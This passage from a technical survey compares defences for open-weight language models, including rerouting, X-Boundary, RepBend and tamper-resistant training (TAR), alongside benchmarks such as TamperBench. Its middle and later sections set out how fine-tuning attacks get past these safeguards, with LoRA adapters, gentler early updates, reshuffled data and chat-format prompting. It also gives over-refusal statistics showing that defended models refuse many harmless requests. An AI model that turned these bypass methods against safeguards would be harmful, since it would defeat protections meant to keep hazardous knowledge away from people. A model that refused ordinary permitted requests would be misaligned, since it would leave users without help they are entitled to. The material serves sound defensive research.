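The clearest side effect of rerouting is over-refusal, which neither MT-Bench nor the Open LLM average measures. When Zou and colleagues gave the models 500 non-toxic English requests in the WildChat test, rerouting raised Llama's refusals from 11 to 31. For the rerouted models, they looked for stock refusal phrases and also measured perplexity (how improbable a text is), which helps catch answers that turn into nonsense.

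An outside test of the released Llama model found a far larger effect on OR-Bench, where refusals rose from 4% to 38.5%. This is partly because the benchmark's harmless prompts deal with sensitive subjects and models tend to over-refuse them, as described on Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page. The same tester ran a sample of WildChat and got figures close to the original ones, with refusals rising from 5.5% to 9%. Both measurements therefore seem sound, but they lead to opposite conclusions about how cautious the model is. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20% of the WildChat requests and 9% of the OR-Bench prompts, so the rerouted model was less than half as likely as Claude to refuse on WildChat but more than four times as likely on OR-Bench.

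Real people wrote the requests in WildChat, so the refusal rate on them estimates how often an ordinary user would be refused. But many of these refusals have little to do with danger. Claude declined to write stories about copyrighted characters, for example, and the automatic grader counted some clarifying questions as refusals.

OR-Bench tests whether a model can tell a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous. Its prompts are synthetic, though, and some are worded so suspiciously that a developer might not mind a refusal. Those refusals still matter for judging the defence, because a model can resist more attacks simply by refusing more requests that look suspicious. Some of rerouting's apparent robustness may come from this.

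OR-Bench is better for comparing safeguards, because most WildChat requests are far from the boundary between harmless and harmful, which makes the safeguards look more alike. WildChat is better for estimating how much unnecessary refusals affect an average user, though that average will understate the effect on someone like a nurse who asks about overdoses.

XSTest is a poor test of the released models because its prompts were in their retain set. Yousefpour and colleagues found that the released Llama model answered 85.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, about as many as the original model. But it answered 52.4% of the harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, compared with 92.0% for the original. When they trained their own rerouted model on different data, it answered 89.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts, and attacks on it succeeded 8.6% of the time, compared with 8.0% for the released model. The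 choice of training data therefore probably caused much of the over-refusal, although their data included other WildJailbreak prompts, which gave the new model an advantage on this test. On Mistral, retraining raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 82.0% to 97.6%, but it also raised attack success from 11.7% to 19.2%.

### Comparison with more refusal training

All these comparisons start from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests. A developer who wants more protection could instead give that model more refusal training. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the options on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using conversations in which the user works toward a harmful goal over several turns. Over-refusal is the average of four tests, including XSTest and OR-Bench. The last two columns show accuracy on school mathematics and programming problems. All figures are percentages.

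| Training | Multi-turn attack success | Average over-refusal | OR-Bench refusals | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 58.5 | 9.4 | 8.0 | 79.1 | 59.2 |
| Supervised refusals | 19.5 | 37.2 | 22.0 | 76.2 | 54.3 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 17.5 | 26.7 | 17.3 | 75.6 | 58.5 |
| Rerouting | 16.5 | 34.8 | 36.0 | 78.5 | 59.8 |
| X-Boundary | 16.5 | 14.8 | 8.0 | 78.7 | 59.8 |

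Rerouting reduced mathematical ability less than either form of refusal training and caused about as much over-refusal as supervised refusal training. It did worst on OR-Bench, consistent with the outside test of the released model. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Chat, over-refusal was nearly the same after rerouting (47.8%) and supervised refusal training (47.2%), but the multi-turn attack succeeded 23.5% of the time after rerouting, compared with 52.0% after supervised refusal training.

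Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, ran a similar comparison with different data and single-turn attacks. On Mistral, rerouting produced less over-refusal than DPO (37.5% against 59.7%) and a lower attack success rate (9.3% against 16.9%). On Llama, DPO blocked slightly more attacks but over-refused more. Rerouting's advantage on over-refusal is even clearer in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), where the rate on Llama-3-8B was 16.5% with rerouting and 39.5% with refusal training.

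A rerouted model refuses noticeably more harmless requests than the chat model it starts from. It usually doesn't refuse noticeably more than a chat model with enough extra refusal training to resist similar attacks, and it tends to keep slightly more ability than that model. These comparisons use particular refusal training recipes, and a better recipe might change the result.

Low over-refusal can also mean that the training hardly worked. When Zhang and colleagues applied rerouting to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, over-refusal rose only from 15.1% to 15.6%, but attack success fell only from 18.1% to 16.9%. Lu and colleagues also found little effect on a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into Llama-8B, where plain harmful requests still succeeded 52.8% of the time, down from 55.4%.

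### Why harmless requests get caught

To find out where the confusion arises, Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of three chat models to separate harmful requests from ordinary harmless ones. The classifiers did this accurately, but when given harmless requests that models tend to refuse, they labelled most of them as harmful. These requests also had a higher cosine similarity to harmful requests than ordinary harmless requests did.

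This is the situation in the two-dimensional example, where one representation has to turn and a nearby one has to stay still. The original losses don't resolve this conflict directly, because each compares a text's new representation only with its old one. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* that the original method has no term that separates harmless representations from harmful ones.

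Ordinary refusal training can also cause over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this to cues in the harmful training requests. Some of these cues are harmless, but the model learns to refuse requests that contain them.

### Separating harmless text from harmful text

Lu and colleagues add a third loss to move the two groups apart. It uses harmless requests that lie close to harmful ones, together with helpful answers. If *b* is the representation of such an example and *r′* is the new representation of a refusal to a harmful request, then

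*separation loss = max(0, cos(r′, b))*

The training uses refusals here because the representations of harmful text mostly end up close to those of refusals after rerouting. Like the rerouting loss, it aims for a right angle between representations. Each borderline request also gets a new retain example, which keeps the request's representation near the original.

In the comparison on Llama, this method, X-Boundary, resisted the multi-turn attack as well as rerouting did and cut average over-refusal from 34.8% to 14.8%. The OR-Bench result is less impressive than it looks because the 500 borderline requests in the training data came from the same collection as the test prompts, although the team removed overlaps. An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Chat separates the effect of the data from the effect of the loss. Each figure is the percentage of harmless requests refused.

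| Training | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 20.4 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 43.7 |
| Rerouting + borderline examples | 18.0 | 28.3 | 6.3 | 25.0 |
| Rerouting + borderline examples + separation loss | 10.4 | 16.7 | 5.3 | 15.0 |

Adding the borderline examples nearly eliminated the problem on OR-Bench but hardly helped on XSTest and OKTest, whose prompts are handwritten. The separation loss reduced refusals on both of those tests, which is better evidence that it generalises. Attack success rose by two points on one multi-turn attack and barely changed on the other two.

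X-Boundary looked less effective when Zhang and colleagues tested it with their own training data. On Llama, it over-refused slightly less often than rerouting (41.8% versus 45.2%), but attacks succeeded more often (11.3% versus 7.5%). The benefit was clearer on Mistral, where over-refusal fell from 37.5% to 27.4% and attack success rose by less than two percentage points.

Their own method reduces the pressure on harmful examples that closely resemble harmless ones. They average the representations of 1,000 harmless but often refused requests, and compute the cosine similarity *cᵢ* between this average and each harmful example in a batch. The example's rerouting loss then gets the weight

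*wᵢ = exp(−cᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−cⱼ ÷ τ)*

where the temperature *τ* controls how much the weights differ. In a batch of two examples with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.69. The training therefore reroutes the unmistakably harmful example harder.

They also insert the start of a harmful answer before each refusal in the retain set, much as Qi and colleagues do in recovery training. The purpose here is to make the model less quick to refuse based on the request alone.

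With both changes, Llama refused 25.4% of harmless requests on average, down from 40.3% before any added training. Its MMLU score stayed within 0.2 points of the original. Part of the drop in refusals may again come from training on prompts from OR-Bench, but the refusal rate on FalseReject, a separate test, also fell from 44.4% to 24.8%.

The method gives up some protection in return. Plain harmful requests from HarmBench succeeded 11.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% after ordinary rerouting and 16.7% for the original model. One would expect this from a method that pushes less hard near the boundary. In a separate experiment on Llama, the inserted openings alone produced a similar trade-off. They lowered refusals on the hardest OR-Bench prompts from 74.7% to 67.8% but raised HarmBench attack success from 11.7% to 15.4%.

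### Stronger rerouting

Yousefpour and colleagues developed a variant called RepBend that instead pushes harmful representations harder. It replaces the cosine with the distance between the old and new representations. Distance has no upper limit, whereas the cosine loss stops pushing once the two are at a right angle. Another term in the loss draws the new representations of harmful text towards each other, so that the model responds to harmful requests more consistently.

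In tests on Llama, RepBend lowered average attack success to 3.1%, compared with 8.6% for rerouting trained on the same data. This extra protection came with a drop in average capability, from 66.6 with rerouting to 65.9 with RepBend. The original model scored 67.1. The RepBend model still answered 84.1% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 89.2% of those in WildJailbreak.

The side effects looked much worse on other prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, RepBend refused 76.0% of harmless requests on Llama and 81.1% on Mistral. The Llama version refused 97.4% of the hardest OR-Bench prompts, although the original model already refused 65.2% of them. Yousefpour and colleagues mention that RepBend is sensitive to its settings, so a different training run may explain part of the gap. Simko and colleagues add that its distance term can grow without limit unless training stops at the right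 time. Their variant uses relative distances and explicitly separates harmless from harmful text.

### Reading activations instead of rerouting them

A developer who hosts a model can also monitor its activations without changing its weights. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect harmful activations and replace the answer with a refusal. They set its threshold so that the Llama system refused 6.2% of WildChat requests, the same share as the rerouted model. Average attack success over five settings fell from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. The classifier provided most of rerouting's protection with the same over-refusal and without changing the model's knowledge. But the attackers in this test did not know about the classifier, and attacks designed to fool it might do much better.

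More recent methods adjust the activations while the model runs. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) tests one such method on 16,072 OR-Bench prompts for each setting. As the researchers increased its strength, the model's fluency and ability to follow precise instructions declined faster than its willingness to answer harmless requests. A model with this kind of defence could therefore refuse few harmless requests and still have lost quality. *TERM* (2026) reports both the strongest defence and the fewest unnecessary refusals among eight methods of this kind on three models. With rerouting, unlike with these run-time additions, an attacker who has the weights must at least change the model or find a prompt that gets past the defence.

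## Training against simulated fine-tuning attacks

Rerouting changes how a model represents harmful text, but its training does not account for later changes to the weights. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains against such changes. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous material, measures how much hazardous ability returns, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would restore less of it.

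TAR adapts meta-learning, a family of methods for finding starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. With TAR, the developer instead looks for starting weights from which hazardous material is hard to learn. The first published results were too optimistic about how well such weights preserve the model's other capabilities.

### How the training works

TAR has two stages. The first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to survive tampering. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used a method they call Random Mapping. It assigns each token a fixed random vector *r* and trains the token's representation *h* in hazardous text to line up with it:

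*mapping loss = 1 − |cos(h, r)|*

Ordinary text is trained on with the usual next-token loss. Rerouting only trains a representation to move away from its old direction, whereas Random Mapping also trains it toward a new, meaningless one.

In each of the second stage's 750 rounds, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the current model for 64 steps. The developer then runs the attacked copy on hazardous text that the attacker did not train on, and calculates how the copy's weights should change to make it safer. The developer applies that change to the current model and discards the copy. The biology version used six kinds of attack, combining three choices of training text with two learning rates.

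TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift. If the attack moves the weights from *θ* to *θ′*, the training computes the gradient at *θ′* and uses it to update *θ*. Computing the exact gradient would require tracing how each starting weight influences all 64 steps, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights.

The full objective adds a term that protects general ability:

*total loss = λ · tamper-resistance loss of the attacked model + μ · retain loss of the unattacked model*

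The weight *μ* was always 1, while *λ* was 4 for biology and cybersecurity and 3 for chemistry. A toy model with a single parameter illustrates the effect of *λ*. Suppose the parameter is 2.0 and the attack moves it to 1.5, where the tamper-resistance loss has a slope of 3. The retain loss has a slope of −2 at the original value, so the two terms push the parameter in opposite directions. With a learning rate of 0.1 and *λ* = 1, the parameter falls by 0.1 × (3 − 2), to 1.9. With *λ* = 4, it falls by 0.1 × (12 − 2), to 1.0, even though raising it would reduce the retain loss.

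The retain loss has two parts:

*retain loss = next-token loss + ‖h − h₀‖²*

Here *h* is the model's current representation of ordinary text and *h₀* is its representation after the first stage. The second part helped the model keep its general capability and resist attacks. In the September 2024 preprint by Tamirisa and colleagues, leaving it out lowered general accuracy from 54.9% to 49.6% and raised accuracy on hazardous questions after attack from 31.3% to 38.7%.

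This training takes far more computation than rerouting. The simulated attacks alone used about 3.1 million examples (48,000 steps of 64), while rerouting used 2,400 (150 steps of 16). Even with eight A100 graphics processors, the team had to save computation. They measured the tamper-resistance loss at several points along each 64-step attack, for example every fourth step, so that one long attack also served as many shorter ones. Lengthening the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps made the protection last longer, so a developer can get more resistance by using more computation.

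### Why maximising entropy worked better

The obvious defence against a fine-tuning attack is to maximise the loss that the attacker is trying to minimise. This loss is the cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Earlier work on small language models had used this approach. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first steps of each simulated attack and then quickly fell, so the defence made the attack start from a higher loss but did not slow it.

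They got better results by maximising entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens:

*entropy = −Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v)*

Suppose a model with a four-token vocabulary puts 97% of its probability on a wrong token and 1% on each of the others, including the correct one. Its cross-entropy is 4.61 and its entropy is 0.17. A second model that gives every token 25% has a cross-entropy and an entropy of 1.39. Maximising cross-entropy therefore favours the first model, whereas maximising entropy favours the second.

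A plausible reason for the difference is that a model has to recognise the correct token to avoid it. Training it to be wrong may therefore preserve the knowledge the attacker wants, and a few steps of fine-tuning can make the model prefer the correct token again. The entropy term doesn't single out the correct token. It also has a maximum, 11.76 for Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, whereas cross-entropy can grow without limit and make training diverge. This maximum can't fully explain the difference, though, because the team capped the cross-entropy in their comparison and the attacker still recovered.

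By the end of training with an entropy objective, the attacked model stayed close to maximum entropy throughout the 64 simulated steps. In one longer test, it stayed close to maximum entropy for about 200 steps, and the attacker's loss remained above 7 for all 1,000 steps. In fewer than 20 steps, the same attack on a model trained with LLMU, an unlearning method, brought the loss down to the level at which knowledge usually returns.

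In biology, an adaptation of the earlier cross-entropy method preserved less general capability than TAR and gave weaker protection against attacks. General accuracy fell to 49.1%, compared with 54.7% for TAR, and accuracy on hazardous questions after attack averaged 50.6%, compared with 35.2% for TAR.

### The loss of general accuracy

The ICLR 2025 version of the paper reports 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biology model and 24 on each of the other two. Each attack lasted 500 steps, and the scores are averages of three repeats. General accuracy is the MMLU score excluding subjects related to the hazard. The comparison is RMU, an unlearning method. The last column gives the exchange rate, where harm is measured by accuracy on hazardous questions (WMDP) after the attack.

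| Hazard | Model | General accuracy (%) | WMDP before attack (%) | WMDP after attack, average (%) | Points lost per point prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Refusal-trained | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 | – |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 0.27 |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 0.36 |
| Chemistry | Refusal-trained | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 | – |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 0.33 |
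| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 0.57 |
| Cybersecurity | Refusal-trained | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 | – |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 0.33 |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 0.42 |

TAR lowered general accuracy by 12.6, 11.7 and 7.5 points, or 10.6 on average. In biology, RMU lowered it by only 1.5 points and suppressed the targeted knowledge almost as well as TAR before any attack. But fine-tuning restored most of it, while the TAR model stayed about ten points above chance on average.

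RMU has the better ratio in all three subjects, but it prevents only 5.6 points of harm in biology. A developer who needs to prevent 35 points can't do so by applying RMU six times.

Individual attacks also differed widely from the averages. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the TAR model at 30% accuracy or below, close to chance. The two that trained low-rank adapters (LoRA) brought it back to 68% and 62%. Two others used learning rates well below those in the simulated attacks and reached about 60%. An attacker needs only one attack to succeed, so the harm that TAR prevents in biology is closer to 2.5 points than to 35.3, and the exchange rate rises from 0.36 to about 5. TAR held up better in chemistry and cybersecurity, where the most successful attacks reached 38% and 36%, about ten points below the refusal-trained model.

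TAR's protection depends on which attacks the developer simulates. Early versions of the biology model failed when the attacker fine-tuned on harmless and hazardous text in separate phases. Adding a short version of this attack to the training reduced accuracy after such attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. However, developers can only patch a model before releasing its weights, and attackers can keep looking for weaknesses afterwards.

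### Which stage is expensive

Part of the capability loss comes from the initial safeguard, which provides little tamper resistance on its own. Tamirisa and colleagues trained biology models with only one of the two stages.

| Training | General accuracy (%) | WMDP before attack (%) | WMDP after attack, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-trained | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
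| Simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both stages (TAR) | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The initial safeguard alone lowers general accuracy by 7.6 points, and training against simulated attacks alone lowers it by 4.8. Together these make 12.4 points, almost exactly the loss when both stages are used. So about three-fifths of TAR's accuracy loss comes from the initial safeguard, which isn't meant to resist tampering.

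Adding the initial safeguard to the simulated attacks barely changed accuracy after attack, which fell from 35.5% to 35.2%, but it reduced accuracy before attack from 47.3% to 28.1%. Developers need that reduction because, without it, the model is more dangerous as released than after the average attack. If the higher of the two scores is counted as the harm, the simulated attacks alone prevent 23.2 points of harm for a capability loss of 4.8 points, or 0.21 points lost per point prevented. The initial safeguard then prevents another 12.1 points for a loss of 7.8, or 0.64 points lost per point prevented.

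Starting from RMU instead of Random Mapping might remove much of the capability loss, since RMU reached 31.2% before attack with a loss of 1.5 points. Tamirisa and colleagues say the first stage can use a wide variety of existing methods. It is unclear whether RMU's loss would stay that small through 750 rounds of adversarial training.

### The price of the last few points

The developer can also adjust the cost through *λ*, the weight on tamper resistance. With *λ* = 1, the biology model had a general accuracy of 62.5% and scored 39.9% on hazardous questions after attack. With *λ* = 4, general accuracy was 54.7% and the score after attack was 35.2%. Compared with the refusal-trained model, the lighter setting costs

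*(67.3 − 62.5) ÷ (70.5 − 39.9) = 4.8 ÷ 30.6 = 0.16*

points of general accuracy per point of harm prevented. Moving from the lighter to the heavier setting costs

*(62.5 − 54.7) ÷ (39.9 − 35.2) = 7.8 ÷ 4.7 = 1.66*

which is about ten times as much. The heavier setting gives up most of the lost accuracy to gain less than a seventh of the protection. A developer might reasonably choose the lighter one, and the headline loss of 12.6 points reflects a decision to push resistance as far as it would go.

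The heavier setting's tradeoff looked better in the preprint, where it lowered accuracy after attack by 9.5 points, from 40.8% to 31.3%, and general accuracy by 7.6 points. That is 0.80 points of general accuracy lost for each point of reduction in accuracy after attack. This ratio doubled when the team retrained the main model on corrected data and revised the attacks.

The full TAR model probably differs from the *λ* = 1 model and both single-stage models in training data as well as in the settings under study. Its pre-attack scores changed between the preprint and the conference version, while those of the other three models stayed identical, so the team probably attacked the old comparison models again without retraining them. The full model's general accuracy changed by only 0.2 points between versions, so the effect on the estimated capability loss is probably small.

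The *λ* = 1 model also scores higher on general knowledge than the model with only the initial safeguard (62.5% against 59.7%). The second stage includes training on ordinary text, which seems to repair some of the damage from the first stage when the weight on tamper resistance is low enough.

### The refusal version

Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to protect refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refuses most harmful requests, so they did not need to add an initial safeguard. The simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on the worse answer in each pair from a preference dataset. The tamper-resistance loss is the DPO loss, which is lower when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. Training took 100 rounds with *λ* = 0.1, followed by 100 steps of ordinary instruction training to recover some conversational ability.

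In the tests, five attacks fine-tuned each model for ten passes over 541 conversations in which the assistant complies with harmful requests. The harm columns show attack success rates on HarmBench.

| Model | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Harmful requests fulfilled before fine-tuning (%) | Harmful requests fulfilled after fine-tuning, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-trained | 8.1 | 14.7 | 72.5 |
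| Rerouting | 8.0 | 1.4 | 84.8 |
| TAR | 6.3 | 31.4 | 63.9 |

TAR lowered the model's MT-Bench score by 1.8 points and harm after tampering by 8.6 points. With MT-Bench rescaled to 100, the model lost about 2.1 MT-Bench points for each point of harm prevented. The TAR model still fulfilled almost two-thirds of harmful requests after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it fulfilled more than twice as many as the original model.

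The rerouted model, by contrast, kept nearly all of its MT-Bench score and did best as long as nobody changed its weights, but it was the most harmful of the three after fine-tuning.

Which model is safer overall depends on how often people tamper. If every harmful request counts equally, TAR reduces total harm compared with refusal training only when more than about two-thirds of those requests go to tampered copies, and rerouting does so only when fewer than about half do. For a model that runs on its developer's servers, TAR would increase total harm. Tamirisa and colleagues say that safety before fine-tuning was not their priority, and they suggest combining TAR with a strong safeguard such as rerouting.

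### Repeating the attacks

The preprint mainly claimed that TAR withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. It reported 28 attacks, some lasting 5,000 steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested that claim on the released biology models. It focused on the knowledge version of TAR because the reported benefit for refusals was marginal.

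They first repeated three of the original attacks, each 1,000 steps long, with the original code. They ran each attack five times, and the only substantial change was to shuffle the training examples differently in each run. According to the preprint, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, not far below the original model's 71%. An attacker who fails once can try again, and five attempts take about 5,000 steps, compared with the 48,000 that the defender simulated.

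The attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the original training code with a widely used library. To find out why some attacks failed, they plotted the attacker's loss and saw it spike sharply in the first few steps because of extremely large gradients. The resulting updates seem to damage the model so badly that it can no longer learn much. When the attack began with smaller updates, the spike largely disappeared, the loss fell steadily, and most of the hazardous knowledge returned. This change did not noticeably increase the compute needed.

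This weakens the argument for entropy. Tamirisa and colleagues rejected the cross-entropy loss because it disrupted only the start of an attack, but the entropy loss also appears to depend on early disruption. Their limitations section fits this explanation. Whenever the TAR model still scored low on hazardous questions after an attack, its general accuracy was also low, so the attack had broken the model.

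Fine-tuning on ordinary text that TAR was meant to leave alone also brought back much of the hazardous knowledge. That text doesn't contain the knowledge, so the model must still have had it. An attacker didn't need to fine-tune the first released model at all. Putting the test questions in the model's usual chat format and reading its full answers raised accuracy from about 25% to more than 45%.

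Qi and colleagues found similar problems with representation noising (RepNoise), so the weakness is not limited to defences trained against simulated attacks. RepNoise trains the representations of harmful answers to look like random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, the worst of five runs at two of the three learning rates made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also restored much of the harmful behaviour.

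They also object to averaging over attacks. Of the 28 attacks in the preprint, 20 were variants of fine-tuning on the same dataset and only two used the adapters that reliably defeated TAR, so the most effective method had little influence on the average. They compare a good security claim to the rating of a safe, which is limited but clear about what it covers. The rating might certify that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

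### How the claim changed

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problems to two errors, one of which was in the retain data. A set of general instructions contained much of the biology that the model was supposed to lose, so the training protected some of that knowledge. The official repository for *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* lists a corrected model, TAR-Bio-v2, under 14 October 2024. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the chat format no longer raised the corrected model's score.

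The second error made the attacks look weaker than they were. A software library overrode the random seeds that set the order of the training examples, so the test attacks used only orders that had already appeared in the model's own training. After this was corrected, the outcome of 1,000-step attacks varied widely, but the attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in every order the team tried.

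In their final revision, from February 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to "hundreds of steps". They use 500-step attacks and repeat each one three times. TAR's average accuracy on hazardous biology questions after attack was 35.2%, up from 31.3% in the earlier version, even though the attacks were shorter.

The revised claim is partly compatible with the re-test, because the repeated attacks in the re-test ran for 1,000 steps. But in the team's own tests, 500-step attacks with adapters had already restored most of the biology knowledge. "Hundreds of steps" is accurate for most of the attacks the team tried, but an attacker could use one of the others.

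### Abilities that MMLU did not measure

In the re-test, Qi and colleagues also ran the refusal-trained model and both TAR biology models on a wider set of tests, which changed the estimate of how much TAR reduces capability. All scores are percentages except MT-Bench, which is out of ten.

| Test | Refusal-trained | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
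| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| MT-Bench | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |

The MMLU results agree well with the original paper, so that measurement was sound, but it missed most of the damage because it only compares the probabilities of four answer letters. School mathematics requires the model to write out a solution, and the TAR models often began one and then drifted into strings of unrelated words and code.

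Even the scores in the table overstate what the corrected model can do with any single prompt format. Its results depend heavily on whether the prompt begins with a special token that marks the start of a text, and Qi and colleagues reported the better result for each test. With the token, the model scored 5.3 on MT-Bench but solved none of the programming problems. Without it, the model solved 21.1% of those problems but scored only 2.3 on MT-Bench. This sensitivity may help explain why Che and colleagues measured such a low MT-Bench score for TAR.

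The TAR models also did worse on harmless biology. Qi and colleagues asked 100 basic questions, such as what microbiology is, and measured the perplexity of the answers. Perplexity was 3.8 for the refusal-trained model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the corrected one, which often replied with gibberish. Cleaning the retain data closed the loophole in the chat format, but it also seems to have removed text that helped the model retain ordinary biology. The original measure of general accuracy could not detect this loss because it leaves out the subjects closest to the hazard.

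TAR also weakened the model's existing refusals. With the corrected model, the share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 4.3% to 18.8% on the HEx-PHI benchmark and from 22.2% to 32.2% on SORRY-Bench. The biology training contains nothing to preserve refusals of other requests, and fine-tuning for unrelated purposes is known to erode refusals.

In the re-test, the model lost much more capability for each point of harm prevented than the original averages showed. The best repeated attacks exceeded 60%, so TAR prevented at most about 11 points of harm in biology. For each of those points, the model lost about one point on MMLU and more than six points in school mathematics.

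Tamper-resistant training may also harm users who fine-tune the model for legitimate purposes. Fine-tuning on economics text worked normally, but Tamirisa and colleagues warn that the model may perform poorly at everything if a user's data contains some of the restricted material. A biology laboratory might struggle to make sure its data contains none.

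## Many defences measured under one protocol

TAR appeared to reduce capability far more when Qi and colleagues tested abilities that its developers had not measured. Any defence whose capability loss has been measured only in its own paper could also look worse on other tests, and developers of different defences rarely choose the same tests. The table compares three defences. T-Vaccine, the only new one, trains selected layers to stay safe while the training process disturbs the model's internal activations.

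| Defence | Starting model | Attack | Measure of harm | Measure of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Prompts and steered activations | Harmful requests fulfilled | Six knowledge and reasoning tests, MT-Bench |
| TAR (biology) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Fine-tuning on hazardous text | Hazardous questions answered correctly | MMLU without related subjects |
| T-Vaccine | Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuning on data that is 10% harmful | Share of harmful answers | Accuracy on the task in the fine-tuning data |

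Rerouting lost half a point on its capability measure, and TAR lost 12.6 points on a different one. T-Vaccine's developers reported 92.4% accuracy on the user's own task, which shows that the model can still learn something new but not whether it kept its earlier general knowledge. The harm figures are also hard to compare, because a defence can look strong if its developers tested it with weak attacks.

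Ranking defences fairly requires using the same models, attacks and tests for each one. Casper and colleagues list evaluation under tampering as an open technical problem for open-weight models. TamperBench and TamperTest, both from 2026, are attempts to standardise these evaluations.

### How TamperBench works

Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench to test 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five of them are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the developers of defences had released. The benchmark includes nine tampering methods:

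- Three fine-tune the model on harmful examples, either by changing all its weights, by training a LoRA adapter, or by using examples in another language.
- Three combine harmful examples with the kinds of prompt that people use to get past refusals.
- Two fine-tune on harmless text, to represent a user who weakens the safeguards by accident.
- One leaves the weights alone and optimises the numerical inputs that the model receives in place of words.

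For each pair of model and fine-tuning method, an automated search tries 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the length of training, because an attack can fail at one setting and succeed at another, as the re-test of TAR showed. For the input-optimisation attack, the team instead used settings from earlier work, because one run takes seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack.

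Hossain and colleagues measure harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and other answers score higher the more specific and convincing they are. They measure capability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, where the model has to reason in writing before it chooses an option. From the 40 trials, they keep the most harmful one that stays within the benchmark's cap of a 10% relative loss in MMLU-Pro accuracy.

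The cap is relative to the model under attack, not to the undefended original. If a defence has already reduced accuracy from 0.45 to 0.18, an attacked copy counts as capable above about 0.16, whereas an attacked copy of the undefended model would need about 0.41. A model can therefore have a high harm score even if it is too damaged to be much use to an attacker, so the score has to be reported alongside the capability lost to the defence.

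The cap can also be imprecise. The first version of TamperBench used 140 MMLU-Pro questions, on which the undefended Llama model scored 0.44 and the TAR model 0.16. The permitted drop was about six questions for the undefended model and about two for TAR, so an attack could qualify or fail to qualify by chance.

### The released defences

The released TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Its highest harmfulness score under any of the attacks was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. It therefore lost about 2.3 points of accuracy for each point of reduction in harmfulness.

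Some of the lost accuracy comes from formatting. The TAR model often wrote out an answer without giving its letter, and the automatic grader marked such answers wrong. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of the loss to this, but when they had another language model grade the answers by their content, the score rose only 6 points, from 18% to 24%. Formatting doesn't explain the remaining gap of about 21 points.

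The other four released defences (rerouting, latent adversarial training or LAT, ReFAT, and Triplet) kept MMLU-Pro accuracy at 40% or more. LAT perturbs the model's activations during safety training, and ReFAT simulates an attack that removes the model's internal refusal signal. Triplet is Simko and colleagues' variant of rerouting, which separates harmless from harmful text.

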